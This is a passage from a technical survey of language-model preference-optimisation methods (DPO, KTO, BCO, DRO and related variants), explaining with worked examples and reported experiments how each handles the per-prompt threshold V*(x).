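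If comparisons link every possible response to every other, directly or through a chain, they determine all the gaps between log ratios. The log ratios are then known up to a shared constant, and only one value of that constant makes the probabilities sum to one, which gives π*. Real datasets have comparisons for only a few responses to each prompt, often just two. The loss depends only on the gap between their log ratios, so adding the same amount to both leaves it unchanged. Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, call this "likelihood underdetermination".

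Take the earlier example, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2 for A, B and C and β = 1. Suppose that annotators compare only A and B, many times over. They choose B 73 per cent of the time, and the loss is lowest when B's implicit reward exceeds A's by 1. All the policies below the first row have that gap and the same minimum loss:

| Policy | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 |
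| C unchanged | 0.304 | 0.496 | 0.200 |
| Exact solution | 0.179 | 0.292 | 0.529 |
| C dominant | 0.038 | 0.062 | 0.900 |

The rewards of A and B are both below the threshold of 1.03, so the exact solution lowers both probabilities. Their implicit rewards become −1.03 and −0.03, which are 1 apart. It is correct for B, the preferred response, to become slightly less likely. The policy that leaves C unchanged and raises B to 0.496 is further from the optimum, even though it may look like a better result of training on "B beats A".

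Now suppose that C's reward is −2 instead of 2. The comparisons between A and B stay the same, but the threshold drops to 0.29 and the exact solution raises B's probability to 0.607. Whether B's probability should rise or fall depends on C, which is not in the data. The direction in which the preferred response's probability moves therefore does not by itself show whether training succeeded.

In this example A and B have 80 per cent of the reference probability, which limits how far both can rise. Two long responses from a language model usually have almost none, so both could become a million times more likely, or less likely, together with barely any change to the remaining probabilities.

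Most datasets also have only one label per pair. The loss on that pair then keeps falling as the gap grows, though ever more slowly, so no finite gap minimises it. In practice, the size of the gap depends on the other pairs, the network and when training stops.

### The case that probabilities should fall

Practitioners noticed early that DPO often lowers the probabilities of both responses. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024), which shares two authors with the DPO paper, argues that they should expect this. The argument starts from the average implicit reward over responses drawn from the reference policy:

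E_{y∼π_ref} [ β log ( π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ] = −β KL(π_ref‖π_θ)

The right side is zero when training begins and negative once the policy has changed. In the three-response example, the average at the optimum is −0.33. Developers commonly prepare the reference policy by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the preferred responses alone, which trains the model to imitate them. If the reference then reproduces the distribution of those responses, the identity applies to them, and their average log probability must fall.

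An experiment with a 2.8-billion-parameter model on forum-post summaries fits this account. After SFT, DPO lowered the implicit rewards of both responses while the margin between them grew. Without SFT, the average reward showed little trend, and the preferred responses' rewards stayed above zero.

*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes earlier research as reaching a stronger conclusion, that DPO inevitably lowers the probability of the preferred response. The identity does not support this in general, because it concerns an average over the reference policy. With C's reward at −2, the exact solution raises B's probability.

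The identity also does not show that a particular fall is harmless, because it holds for any policy that differs from the reference, including one that has moved all its probability to nonsense. At the optimum, the average implicit reward equals the reference's mean reward minus V*(x), so there is a correct amount of decline, but checking it requires knowing the threshold. *From r to Q* notes that DPO started from such a reference shifts probability from all the data to "extrapolated responses", and that this could cause overfitting.

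Won, Lee and colleagues (2025) offer another defence in *Differential Information*. They study the ratio π*/π_ref, rescaled to sum to one over all responses. They argue that training sharpens the policy when this distribution is concentrated on a few responses and smooths it when the distribution is spread over many. Smoothing moves probability away from the typical responses, including preferred ones. Their experiments suggest that instruction-following data usually call for smoothing, and that smoothing helps with general instructions while sharpening helps with factual questions. However, their theory assumes a dataset large enough to cover all possible responses, which removes the free level. The theory therefore explains why a fall in the probability of preferred responses can be right, but does not show that DPO on sparse data will produce the right fall.

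### Likelihood displacement

In *Unintentional Unalignment* (ICLR 2025), Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) examine where the lost probability goes. They define likelihood displacement as a fall in the average log probability of the preferred responses while the training loss also falls. They call it benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

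Their simplest experiment removes most complications. Each prompt contains a statement, and the model answers with a single token whether it agrees. The researchers fine-tuned three models on the preferred tokens and then ran DPO on one randomly chosen prompt. They repeated this for ten prompts and averaged the largest drop that occurred during training:

| Model | Preferred | Dispreferred | Probability of preferred token | Notable gains with a different meaning |
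|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | none listed |

The largest drop, in the last row, was benign because the probability moved to other spellings of "yes". In the other rows, some of the probability moved to answers with the opposite meaning, so the size of the drop is a poor guide to how harmful it is.

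A second experiment used DPO to train two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to refuse unsafe requests from the SORRY-Bench test set. Each model wrote two responses to every request, and an automatic judge labelled each response as a refusal or not. If only one response was a refusal, it was preferred. Otherwise, a reward model chose between them. Both models already refused most requests, so over 70 per cent of the pairs consisted of two refusals. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training requests fell from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent for Gemma and from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent for Llama, with similar drops on held-out requests.

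The defence from the previous section does not work here. If every refusal has a higher reward than every compliant answer, the average of exp(r/β) over refusals is above the average over all responses. The exact solution must then raise the total probability of refusing, even though individual refusals could rightly lose probability to better-worded ones. The models lowered that total, although refusing was the only behaviour the training was meant to strengthen.

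### Why similar responses fall together

The loss does not constrain the common level, so it depends on the network's structure and the path of training. A language model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of an internal vector for the text so far and a vector for the token. For a pair of single-token responses, Razin and colleagues show that a small training update to the internal vector favours tokens whose vectors point in the same direction as the preferred token's vector minus the dispreferred one's. This subtraction removes whatever the two vectors have in common. If "No" is preferred to "Never", which has a similar meaning, the remaining difference may point more towards "Yes" than towards "No".

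For longer responses, the analysis leads to a similarity score, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES). With H_w and H_l for the sums of the internal vectors over the tokens of each response,

CHES = H_w · H_l − ‖H_w‖²

A higher CHES score predicts a larger fall in the preferred response's probability. The analysis treats the internal vectors as freely adjustable and considers only instantaneous changes, so the researchers tested it on real training. They sorted two public preference datasets by CHES, took 512 pairs at each of five points in the ranking, and trained on each subset separately. On UltraFeedback, one of the two datasets, the order of the scores exactly matched the order of the drops. Training on pairs with low scores even raised the preferred response's probability. The number of edits between the two texts, another measure of similarity, did not predict the drops.

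The shape of the logarithm also contributes. Raising a probability from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.18 to its logarithm, while lowering one from 0.5 to 0.4 subtracts 0.22. Lowering the dispreferred response's probability therefore widens the gap more than raising the preferred response's probability by the same amount. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) identifies this asymmetry and notes that, when both probabilities fall, the probability they lose must go to responses outside the data. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* also describes a "squeezing effect", in which DPO moves probability from almost all responses to the one that was already most likely under the model. Its method uses prior knowledge to weaken the downward push on the dispreferred response.

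### Remedies that fix the level

A common remedy adds an SFT term, −log π_θ(y_w|x), to the DPO loss. Unlike the DPO loss, this term depends on the common level, and it favours making the preferred response more likely. Razin and colleagues found that it prevented the drop in refusals. But the term does not depend on V*(x). In the three-response example it would push B up, whereas the exact solution lowers it. Guo and colleagues similarly object that the supervised or regression terms added by methods such as DPO-Positive and Cal-DPO may work against the original aim of the training.

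Razin and colleagues raised refusal rates more by training on only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores than by adding the SFT term. Keeping up to 15 per cent worked similarly, but the refusal rate fell when they kept more. Filtering removes the pairs most likely to lower the probabilities of both responses, but it discards most of the data and does not determine the level. The researchers do not claim that harmful displacement is universal, since DPO has produced many useful models, and they leave open whether their filter helps with general instructions.

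Guo and colleagues change the loss itself. They first show that DPO's loss, averaged over all pairs from a distribution μ, has the same gradient as

−β E_{y∼μ} [ s(y) log π_θ(y|x) ] + ½ E_{y₁,y₂∼μ} [ KL( B(½) ‖ B( σ( r̂(x,y₁) − r̂(x,y₂) ) ) ) ]

Here s(y) is the response's average chance of winning against another response from μ, minus one half, and B(p) is the Bernoulli distribution with success probability p. The left term raises responses that usually win and lowers those that usually lose. The right term, the regulariser, penalises any difference between implicit rewards. It uses no labels, so it can include responses that nobody has compared. Ordinary DPO evaluates it only on the labelled pairs, which leaves the common level of the implicit rewards unconstrained.

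Including every response would again require an impossible sum, so the PRO method lumps all the unlabelled responses into one "hyper response", whose probability is 1 minus the total for the labelled ones. For paired data, one version of PRO amounts to DPO with extra comparisons in which each labelled response ties with the hyper response. At the optimum, responses that win more than they lose have a higher log ratio than the hyper response, and those that lose more have a lower one. A strong enough regulariser guarantees that this optimum exists.

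PRO thus fixes the level by assuming that the unseen responses are neither better nor worse than the labelled ones. With comparisons of A and B only, it would place C's log ratio between theirs. B would then have the highest ratio and have to rise above its reference probability, whereas in the exact solution C rises and B falls. The assumption protects against runaway shifts of probability to unseen responses, but it contains no information about V*(x).

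The protection may still be worth having. In a test with a 6.9-billion-parameter model, DPO's responses became much longer during training and its win rate dropped, while PRO's length and win rate stayed steady. Another test used a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained on UltraFeedback, with the best β chosen for each method. PRO scored 29.0 against DPO's 19.2 on IFEval, which tests following explicit instructions, and 6.06 against 5.52 on MT-Bench, which tests conversation. On AlpacaEval 2, an automatic comparison of answers, PRO led 20.2 to 18.4 per cent after a correction for length, and the two methods were level without it.

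### Adding ratings to pairs

Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026) observe in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* that "B beats A" can describe two good responses, two bad ones, or one of each. It makes sense to imitate both responses in the first case and to avoid both in the second. They add a rating gap g to each comparison, which estimates how much better the preferred response is. Many datasets already contain ratings, often from another language model.

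With Δ for the implicit reward of the preferred response minus that of the other, their two main losses for a pair are

RDPO: −log σ( Δ − (β/β₁) g )

ML-RDPO: −log σ(Δ) + (g − Δ)² / (2s²)

The constants β₁ and s² are smaller when the ratings are more reliable. RDPO requires a wider policy gap for pairs whose ratings are further apart. ML-RDPO combines the DPO loss with a regression on the rating gap, so each pair has a finite best value of Δ even if it has only one label. Known error bounds for DPO grow exponentially with the reward range. Viano and colleagues prove that accurate ratings avoid this growth and that moderate rating errors do limited damage. In tests with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, RDPO had the highest average win rate against the reference model, followed by ML-RDPO. Both did better than DPO and methods that use ratings alone.

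However, both losses contain only differences, so they leave the common level free. They treat two excellent responses rated 9 and 8 the same as two poor ones rated 2 and 1, because the rating gap is the same. A finite target for the gap is not enough to prevent displacement either. IPO, a variant of DPO, trains the gap between log ratios towards a fixed value of 1/(2β), and Razin and colleagues also observed displacement with IPO. A method that used the two ratings separately could distinguish the excellent pair from the poor one, but it would have to compare each rating with V*(x), which the subtraction removed, to decide which responses should become more likely.

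## KTO and BCO use one reference point for many prompts

Chat services often ask users for a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single response. Bai and colleagues point out that such data rarely contain a second response to the same prompt, which DPO needs to remove V*(x) by subtraction. Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO) and Binary Classifier Optimization (BCO) instead compare each implicit reward with a reference point, a single number that many prompts share.

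A thumbs-up provides information that a comparison does not, because the user judges the response on its own. But the user's standard need not match V*(x). Users may like a mediocre answer to an easy question, even though the model usually does better, and dislike a flawed answer to a hard question, even though the model usually does worse. The exact solution lowers the probability of the first answer and raises that of the second.

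### KTO's loss and its reference point

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, start from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge gambles. People see outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point, and losses weigh more than equal gains. In the version they adapt, a gain of size g has a value of g^0.88 to the median person, and a loss of the same size has a value of −2.25 g^0.88. KTO replaces these powers with the logistic function σ, which is numerically more stable. With r̂ for the implicit reward, the loss is

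L_KTO(θ) = E [ λ_y − v(x,y) ]

v(x,y) = λ_D σ( r̂(x,y) − β z₀ ) for a desirable response

v(x,y) = λ_U σ( β z₀ − r̂(x,y) ) for an undesirable response

z₀ = KL(π_θ‖π_ref)

The weight λ_y is λ_D for desirable examples and λ_U for undesirable ones, and both default to 1. For unbalanced data, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing weights so that the total weight of the desirable examples is 1 to 1.5 times that of the undesirable ones.

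KTO is based on the assumption that people judge a response against everything the model might have written, so its reference point z₀ is the policy's average log ratio over its own responses. In DPO, the dispreferred response acts as the reference point for the preferred one.

Computing this average would require fresh samples from the policy throughout training, which is slow. KTO instead shifts the responses within a small batch of m examples, so that prompt x₁ gets response y₂, x₂ gets y₃, and the last prompt gets y₁. It then computes

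ẑ₀ = max( 0, (1/m) Σ_i log ( π_θ(y_{i+1}|x_i) / π_ref(y_{i+1}|x_i) ) )

where y_{m+1} means y₁. All m examples share the result. Ethayarajh and colleagues avoid the matching responses because these are often deliberately good or bad examples with unusually large log ratios. However, a response to an unrelated prompt is not something the policy would write for x_i, so the average need not be close to the KL divergence. It can even be negative, which a KL divergence cannot, and the maximum with zero rules this out. The researchers acknowledge that the estimate is biased and that the cut-off at zero adds an upward bias while reducing the variance.

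KTO treats z₀ as a constant when it computes the gradient, which makes training more stable. With u = r̂ − βz₀, the gradient for one example is

∇_θ ℓ = ∓ λ_y β σ(u) ( 1 − σ(u) ) ∇_θ log π_θ(y|x)

with a minus sign for desirable responses and a plus sign for undesirable ones. A small descent step on one example therefore raises the probability of a desirable response and lowers that of an undesirable one, whatever the value of z₀. The reference point affects only the size of the step. The factor σ(u)(1 − σ(u)) is 0.25 at u = 0 and only 0.018 at u = ±4, so KTO almost ignores examples far from the reference point. If training makes unrelated text more likely along with the desirable responses, ẑ₀ rises too. The desirable responses then stay on the steep part of the curve, and training keeps pushing them up.

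### What the reference point measures

KTO's reference point does not estimate V*(x) = β log Z(x). A constant added to every reward for a prompt shifts V*(x) but not the KL divergence. At the start of training z₀ is zero for any rewards. At the optimum, the two quantities are related by

β KL(π*‖π_ref) = E_{y∼π*} [ r(x,y) ] − V*(x)

As Ethayarajh and colleagues themselves note, the implicit reward at the optimum already has the threshold subtracted, so its sign changes at zero. Subtracting a further β KL(π*‖π_ref) for the same prompt gives

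r̂(x,y) − β z₀ = r(x,y) − E_{y′∼π*} [ r(x,y′) ]

V*(x) cancels, much as it does in DPO, but the reward is now compared with the optimal policy's mean reward, which is higher than the threshold. In the earlier three-response example at β = 1, a very rare fourth response with a reward of 1.2 should gain probability because it is above the threshold of 1.03. Under KTO's value function, it would be a loss because it is below the optimal policy's mean reward of 1.35. This affects the size of the update, but the label still determines its direction. With a shared ẑ₀, V*(x) no longer cancels, and the expression becomes r(x,y) − V*(x) − βẑ₀.

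KTO also has no finite target for a response that receives mixed labels. If a share p of users like it and the weights are equal, the expected loss is p + (1 − 2p)σ(u). For any p above one half, this loss keeps falling as u grows. It therefore favours making the response as probable as possible, whether 51 or 99 per cent of users like it. How far each response moves depends on the other examples, how the loss curve flattens and when training stops.

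### BCO's loss and reward shift

Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, treat the problem as ordinary classification. Their classifier predicts a thumbs-up from the implicit reward, and they train it with binary cross-entropy:

L_BCO(θ) = −E_up [ log σ( r̂(x,y) − δ ) ] − E_down [ log σ( δ − r̂(x,y) ) ]

E_up and E_down are averages over the liked and disliked examples. The number δ, which they call the reward shift, is the reference point.

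Their justification is that this loss is an upper bound on the DPO loss. For any numbers a and b,

−log σ(a + b) < −log σ(a) − log σ(b)

because 1/(σ(a)σ(b)) exceeds 1/σ(a + b) by e^(−a) + e^(−b). Take a liked response y_w and a disliked response y_l to the same prompt, and set a = r̂(x,y_w) − δ and b = δ − r̂(x,y_l). The left side is then the DPO loss, where δ has cancelled, and the right side is the cross-entropy. The inequality holds for any δ, and the excess is smallest when δ is halfway between the two implicit rewards. Unpaired data have no such midpoint for each prompt, so BCO uses one for the whole dataset, smoothed with a moving average:

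δ = ½ ( E_up [ r̂(x,y) ] + E_down [ r̂(x,y) ] )

The bound does not imply that the two losses have the same minimum. DPO constrains only differences between implicit rewards, while cross-entropy gives each response its own target. With equal numbers of likes and dislikes, the target for a response that a share p of users like is

r̂(x,y) = δ + log ( p/(1 − p) )

Suppose that users like a response with probability σ(r(x,y) − c), where c is the reward at which they are undecided. The target is then r(x,y) − c + δ, which matches the exact solution, r(x,y) − V*(x), only if δ = c − V*(x). The correct reference point δ therefore falls as V*(x) rises, and a shared δ is correct for every prompt only if V*(x) is the same for all of them.

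BCO's formula for δ does not fix the overall level of the implicit rewards either, because adding a constant to every implicit reward in the dataset shifts δ by the same amount and leaves the loss unchanged.

### An easy prompt and a hard prompt

Suppose β = 1 and c = 0, so users like a response with probability σ(r). The reference policy usually answers the easy prompt well and the hard one badly, but it writes a partly correct answer to each 10 per cent of the time. The dataset contains the same number of labels for each partly correct answer and none for the usual answers.

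| | Easy prompt | Hard prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Reward of the usual answer (90 per cent) | 2 | −2 |
| Reward of the partly correct answer (10 per cent) | 1 | −1 |
| Threshold V*(x) | 1.93 | −1.84 |
| Users who like the partly correct answer | 73 per cent | 27 per cent |
| Its optimal probability | 0.039 | 0.232 |
| Its probability under BCO with δ = 0 | 0.272 | 0.037 |

With δ = 0, BCO moves both probabilities in the wrong direction. The value of δ starts at 0 and stays there if the two answers' implicit rewards move by equal and opposite amounts. No other shared value would correct both errors, because the target for the easy prompt's answer is always 2 above the target for the hard prompt's. The exact implicit rewards are −0.93 for the easy prompt's answer and +0.84 for the hard prompt's. Separate reference points of −1.93 and +1.84 would give these values.

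KTO also moves the answers in the wrong directions, but for a different reason. Most users like the first answer and dislike the second, so with equal weights the average gradient raises the probability of the first and lowers that of the second. A separate z₀ for each prompt would change only how fast this happens. To reverse the directions, KTO would need different labels, or values of λ_D and λ_U that vary by prompt.

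### Correcting for different prompts among likes and dislikes

The bound on the DPO loss assumes that the liked and disliked responses answer the same prompts. User feedback can badly violate this assumption, since hard prompts may attract mostly dislikes. The April 2024 version of BCO therefore weights each disliked example by the ratio of its prompt's frequency among the likes to its frequency among the dislikes. If the data contain equal numbers of likes and dislikes, then by Bayes' rule this ratio equals q(x)/(1 − q(x)), where q(x) is the share of responses to the prompt that users like. Jung and colleagues estimate q(x) with logistic regression on a numerical representation of the prompt's text, so the estimate for one prompt also draws on feedback for similar prompts.

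They present the weight as a way to match the two sets of prompts, but it also changes the target for each response:

r̂(x,y) = δ + log ( p/(1 − p) ) − log ( q(x)/(1 − q(x)) )

The last term depends on the prompt, so it works like a separate threshold for each prompt that uses the prompt's average approval in place of V*(x). In the example, users would like 87 per cent of the reference policy's responses to the easy prompt and 13 per cent of those to the hard one. With these values and δ = 0, the probabilities of the partly correct answers become 0.042 and 0.237, close to the optimal 0.039 and 0.232. This works only if the regression is fitted to labels for typical answers to similar prompts. If it is fitted only to the partly correct answers, q equals p and neither probability changes.

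Jung and colleagues tested the correction on GPT-3.5-turbo responses from the UltraFeedback dataset, counting a helpfulness score of 5 as a like and anything lower as a dislike. This gave chat prompts a fairly even mix of labels and question-answering prompts mostly dislikes. They trained the small model StableLM-2-1.6B and measured how often a judge preferred its answers to GPT-3.5-turbo's. The win rate was 12.2 per cent with plain cross-entropy, 13.8 with the reward shift alone, 14.8 with the prompt weights alone, and 16.2 with both. These are small differences on one model, but another simulation also favoured the weights. When one group of tasks was made rare among the likes, KTO and BCO without the weights did worse than the SFT model on those tasks, while BCO with the weights did better.

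The June 2025 version of the paper defines BCO with the reward shift but not the prompt weights, so its loss has the weakness shown in the two-prompt example.

### The original experiments

Ethayarajh and colleagues compared KTO with DPO on Pythia models of 1.4 to 12 billion parameters and Llama models of 7 to 30 billion, using three public preference datasets. For KTO, they split each pair into one desirable and one undesirable example. GPT-4 compared the models' answers with those that SFT would have used as targets. Without prior SFT, KTO did better than DPO on all three Llama models, and the difference was significant at 7 and 30 billion parameters. On Pythia there was no significant difference. On Llama-7B, KTO still did better than DPO after they discarded up to 90 per cent of the desirable examples.

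They also trained Mistral-7B on the OpenAssistant dataset. In 214 comparisons for each method, human judges preferred KTO's answers to the SFT targets 72.9 per cent of the time and preferred DPO's answers to the targets 62.1 per cent of the time. When KTO was trained on only one response per prompt, which cut the data by 72 per cent, it still beat DPO in GPT-4's judgements.

In another experiment, the researchers tested the reference point by training Zephyr-β-SFT, a fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B, on UltraFeedback and changing one part of the loss at a time. They evaluated the models on GSM8K, which tests school mathematics, BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), which tests reasoning, and AlpacaEval 2, which compares general answers.

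| Method | GSM8K | BBH | AlpacaEval 2 | Mean of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 | 7.8 | 36.1 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 | 12.5 | 39.9 |
| KTO with z₀ = 0 | 49.5 | 49.0 | 12.1 | 38.1 |
| KTO with a log σ value function | 42.5 | 43.2 | 7.4 | 36.4 |

Removing the reference point lowered the scores, but KTO remained clearly ahead of DPO. The shape of the value function mattered more. When BCO's kind of loss was used with KTO's reference point (last row), almost all of the advantage over DPO disappeared.

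Jung and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about the two loss shapes. They trained Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion, using three random seeds and GPT-4o as the judge. On two paired datasets, UltraFeedback and Capybara, BCO performed about as well as DPO, and KTO was generally worse than both. On HelpSteer2, they counted a helpfulness score of 4 as a like and scores of 3 or below as dislikes. BCO beat DPO on all four models there, while KTO beat it only on the two smaller ones. On the paired datasets, cross-entropy with δ = 0 did better than SFT but worse than DPO, and adding the reward shift closed most of the gap with DPO.

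The disagreement may partly reflect training settings. Jung and colleagues used the same settings for every method, apart from the number of passes over the data. Ethayarajh and colleagues say that KTO usually works best with a learning rate 2 to 10 times DPO's, although they used DPO's default rate in most of their own experiments. The losses also differ when the model has made a liked response very unlikely, because KTO's gradient almost vanishes while BCO's stays large. KTO's small gradient protects against wrong labels but can also keep the model from learning correct labels that are hard to learn. The better loss may therefore depend on how noisy the labels are.

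### The dispute over the floor at zero

Jung and colleagues blame KTO's weaker results partly on the rule that ẑ₀ cannot be negative. They cite the result from *From r to Q* that the average implicit reward over the reference policy's responses must fall during training, and argue that this constraint holds the average up and keeps the policy too close to the reference policy. In their experiments, KTO's reference point fell to zero. Ethayarajh and colleagues expect this when the reference policy has already had SFT on the desirable examples, and they suggest setting ẑ₀ to zero in that case to save computation.

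The argument fits cross-entropy better than KTO. If all implicit rewards are near −2 and the reference point is 0, cross-entropy pushes each liked response up about seven times as hard as it pushes each disliked one down, so the average implicit reward rises. KTO pushes liked responses up and disliked ones down equally hard when their implicit rewards are the same. The misplaced reference point reduces both pushes to 42 per cent of their maximum strength, which slows training but does not bring the average back to zero.

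### Later variants

Later work keeps KTO's general form but defines the reference point in different ways. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) uses a separate KL divergence for each prompt. *ToolRec* (2026), which applies KTO to query suggestions in on-device assistants, uses an average over the whole dataset. *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024), which introduced the image method Diffusion-KTO, also describes KTO's reference point as an average over all prompts. A dataset average cannot adapt to an individual prompt, while an exact KL divergence for each prompt restores the cancellation of V*(x) at the optimum.

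*Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) uses a KTO variant that departs further from the original definition. The variant serves as a baseline for unlearning, which tries to remove particular knowledge from a model. All the examples are undesirable, and the reference point comes from the fixed reply "I don't know" to each prompt. This reference point measures how training has changed the probability of that reply, and it has no direct connection with the policy's average response or with V*(x).

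Other papers do not change the reference point. *Humanline* (2025), which studies training on fresh responses, keeps the rule that no gradient passes through z₀. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) builds on KTO for programs and keeps a KL reference point for its whole-output label. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) subtracts a "positive bias" from the negative signal given by dislikes, so that learning one user's tastes does not make the model less helpful in general. It reports consistent gains over its baselines on personalisation tasks. Since these papers address different tasks, we cannot tell from their results which reference point is best.

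Researchers were still basing new methods on KTO in August 2026. BCO appeared at the ACL conference in July 2025. Hugging Face's *BCO Trainer* documentation lists it as an experimental method in version 1.12 of TRL, a library for training language models.

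## DRO and FlowRL learn the threshold with a second network

V*(x) changes from prompt to prompt, so a reference point shared by many prompts cannot match it on every one. In 2024, Richemond and colleagues introduced Direct Reward Optimisation (DRO), which trains a second network alongside the policy to predict V(x) for each prompt. FlowRL, a September 2025 method for training reasoning models, does much the same in different notation, with a second network that learns log Z(x). According to a July 2026 critique, this network contributes mostly noise.

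### DRO's loss and its unique minimum

Each record in DRO's dataset contains a prompt, one response and a numerical reward, such as 1 for a thumbs-up. Training minimises the squared-residual loss L from the first section over stored responses from an unknown distribution μ. A value network with parameters φ outputs the threshold V_φ(x). As the first section shows, (π*, V*) is the only joint minimum if the data cover exactly the responses that the reference can produce, because no other V lets the probabilities sum to one. An optimiser can therefore treat the policy and V as independent variables.

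If the data leave out some responses, the minimum is no longer unique. In the three-response example at β = 1, if the data contain A and B, with rewards 0 and 1, but never C, the loss can reach zero for every V from 0.27 upwards. The probability of C is 0 at V = 0.27, its correct value of 0.529 at V = 1.03, and 0.93 at V = 3. Incomplete data therefore leave the same freedom in DRO as in DPO, even though DRO uses each response's reward and DPO uses only a comparison.

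### The two gradients

Write δ_i for the residual of example i. The gradients for the value network and the policy are

∇_φ L = −Σ_i δ_i ∇_φ V_φ(x_i)

∇_θ L = −β Σ_i [ ( r_i − V_φ(x_i) ) ∇_θ log π_θ(y_i|x_i) − (β/2) ∇_θ ( log ( π_θ(y_i|x_i) / π_ref(y_i|x_i) ) )² ]

A descent step raises V(x) where the residual is positive and lowers it where the residual is negative. For a fixed policy π, the best value is

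V^π(x) = E_{y∼μ} [ r(x,y) − β log ( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ]

This is a plain average, which is much easier to learn than the exponential average in Z(x). It equals V*(x) once the policy is optimal. If the data in the three-response example come from the reference policy, V^π starts at the mean reward, 0.70, and is 1.03 when the policy reaches π*.

Learning V this way avoids the sum over responses, but the data must still show where the high rewards are. In the earlier example with normally distributed rewards and β = 0.1, V* is 5 and a typical stored response has a reward near 0. The optimal policy makes such a response e^50 times less likely than the reference does. It moves that probability to responses with rewards near 10, which no realistic dataset contains.

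In the policy gradient, the first term favours responses whose reward exceeds V(x), and the second penalises the squared log ratio. This penalty has the same gradient as a KL penalty only when the responses come from the current policy, which is not the case in DRO.

Richemond and colleagues divide the policy gradient by β in practice and leave the value gradient unchanged. They found this worked better and suspect the loss is far more sensitive to one set of parameters than to the other. Their printed algorithm also omits a factor of β before the squared penalty. Neither change has any effect at β = 1, which they used for their main results, so those results do not test the rescaling.

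### How an error in V affects the policy

Let π_V be the policy that minimises the loss for a fixed, inexact V. Richemond and colleagues prove that, for every response,

| log ( π_V(y|x) / π*(y|x) ) | ≤ (2/β) max_y | ( V^{π_V}(x) − V(x) ) ( 1 − π_V(y|x)/μ(y|x) ) |

The first bracket compares V with the best value for the fitted policy, and the second measures how far that policy is from the data. If either bracket is zero for every response, π_V equals π*.

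An earlier table showed the three-response example with V = 0.7 and data from the reference policy. The best value for that fitted policy is 0.91, and the largest mismatch with the data is 1.27, for response C. The bound is 0.54, so each probability must lie within a factor of 1.7 of its optimum. The largest actual error is a factor of 1.26. For long responses, π_V/μ can be enormous, and the bound is then informative only if V is extremely accurate.

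By the same analysis, the best single number to replace the value network is the average of V^π(x) over all prompts. It recovers π* if V^{π*}(x), which equals the threshold V*(x), is the same for every prompt.

### DRO against KTO

Richemond and colleagues tested DRO on UltraFeedback, with rewards rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1 over the whole dataset. Several records could share a prompt, so V(x) could not equal each record's reward. They trained instruction-tuned T5 models with 770 million and 3 billion parameters, and a PaLM 2 model judged pairs of answers. The ± figures are standard deviations over five sets of 1,000 test prompts.

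| Comparison | 770 million parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| DRO beats the starting model | 78.9% | 81.5% ± 1.0 |
| KTO beats the starting model | 67.5% | 78.2% ± 0.7 |
| DRO beats KTO | 63.4% ± 1.0 | 57.5% ± 0.8 |

DRO's lead is clear in both columns but smaller for the larger model. DRO also had more information, because it received the numerical rewards while KTO received only labels. These labels marked a response as desirable if its reward was above its batch's average, so the same response could get opposite labels in different batches. For KTO the researchers tried β = 0.1, 1 and 5 and kept 5, which did best, so a still higher value might have done better. For DRO they describe β = 1 as a default, although it was also the best of the same three values. The experiment therefore supports DRO as a whole when numerical rewards are available, but it does not isolate the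 effect of learning the threshold.

An ablation on the smaller model comes closer to doing so. It varied whether V had its own network and whether V differed between prompts. After 10,000 training steps, the win rates against the starting model were:

| | One V for the batch | V for each prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Separate networks | 72.1% | 76.6% |
| One shared network | 57.6% | 55.5% |

With separate networks, a V for each prompt added 4.5 points, and this version won 54.9 per cent of direct comparisons with the single-value version. Sharing one network between policy and value lowered performance far more than using a single V for all prompts. Another variant had no value network and minimised the variance of r minus the implicit reward across a batch of different prompts, which is equivalent to fitting one constant V to each batch. It beat the starting model but did less well than the full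 method.

These experiments date from 2024 and used an encoder-decoder architecture that was already several years old. Richemond and colleagues acknowledge that they tested few tasks and only small models.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning for LLM Multi-Step Reasoning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to individual tokens. Its method, OREO, learns a value for every partial response, so training can assign credit to the few tokens that decide whether a solution is correct. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with OREO reached 52.5 per cent on the MATH benchmark, and using the value network to guide a search over solution steps improved accuracy further.

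### Trajectory balance

Generative flow networks (GFlowNets) solve a related problem. They build an object step by step, for example a molecule from fragments, and aim to produce each finished object with probability proportional to its positive score R. Training treats probability as a fluid that enters at the start, splits at each choice and collects at the finished objects. The total inflow must equal the sum of all the scores, which is the partition function.

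Trajectory balance, a loss that Nikolay Malkin and colleagues introduced in 2022, checks this balance along one complete path. A text has only one path, because a language model writes its tokens from left to right. For a prompt x and response y, the loss is then

( log Z_φ(x) + log π_θ(y|x) − log R(x,y) )²

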